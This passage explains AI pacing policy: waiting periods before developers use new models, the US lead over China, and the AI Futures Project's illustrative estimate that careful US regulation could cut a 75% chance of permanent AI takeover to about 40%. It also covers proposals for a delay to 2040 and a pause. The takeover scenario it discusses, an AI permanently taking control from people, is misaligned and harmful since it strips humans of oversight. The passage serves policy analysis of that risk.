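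The design of a pacing rule can affect who gains from it. Under a waiting period, the public would probably get a new model before its developer could use it for research. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, since society would have longer to adjust. But a foreign lab that bought access to the model, or got it through false accounts, could use it for research while the developer waited.

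A very long wait could also leave American companies doing research with worse models than Chinese labs use. This would happen if Chinese models are four to eight months behind and American companies may use only nine-month-old ones. The Americans would still have more chips, and they could drop the rule if China got too close. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days avoids this problem because it is shorter than the lead.

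The AI Futures Project gave an illustrative example of how a lead of about a year might reduce the risk of AI takeover. Suppose a takeoff at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI permanently takes control from people. Careful regulation in the United States alone might cut this to around 40% without letting China get ahead. That reduction of about 35 percentage points is far more than most safety measures could achieve, but the remaining risk is still enormous.

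The group therefore sees a slowdown by one country mainly as a step towards an agreement with China, which could provide years or even decades of extra time. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Lifland went further than Amodei in December, arguing that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing, and the United States to look for ways to slow China down.
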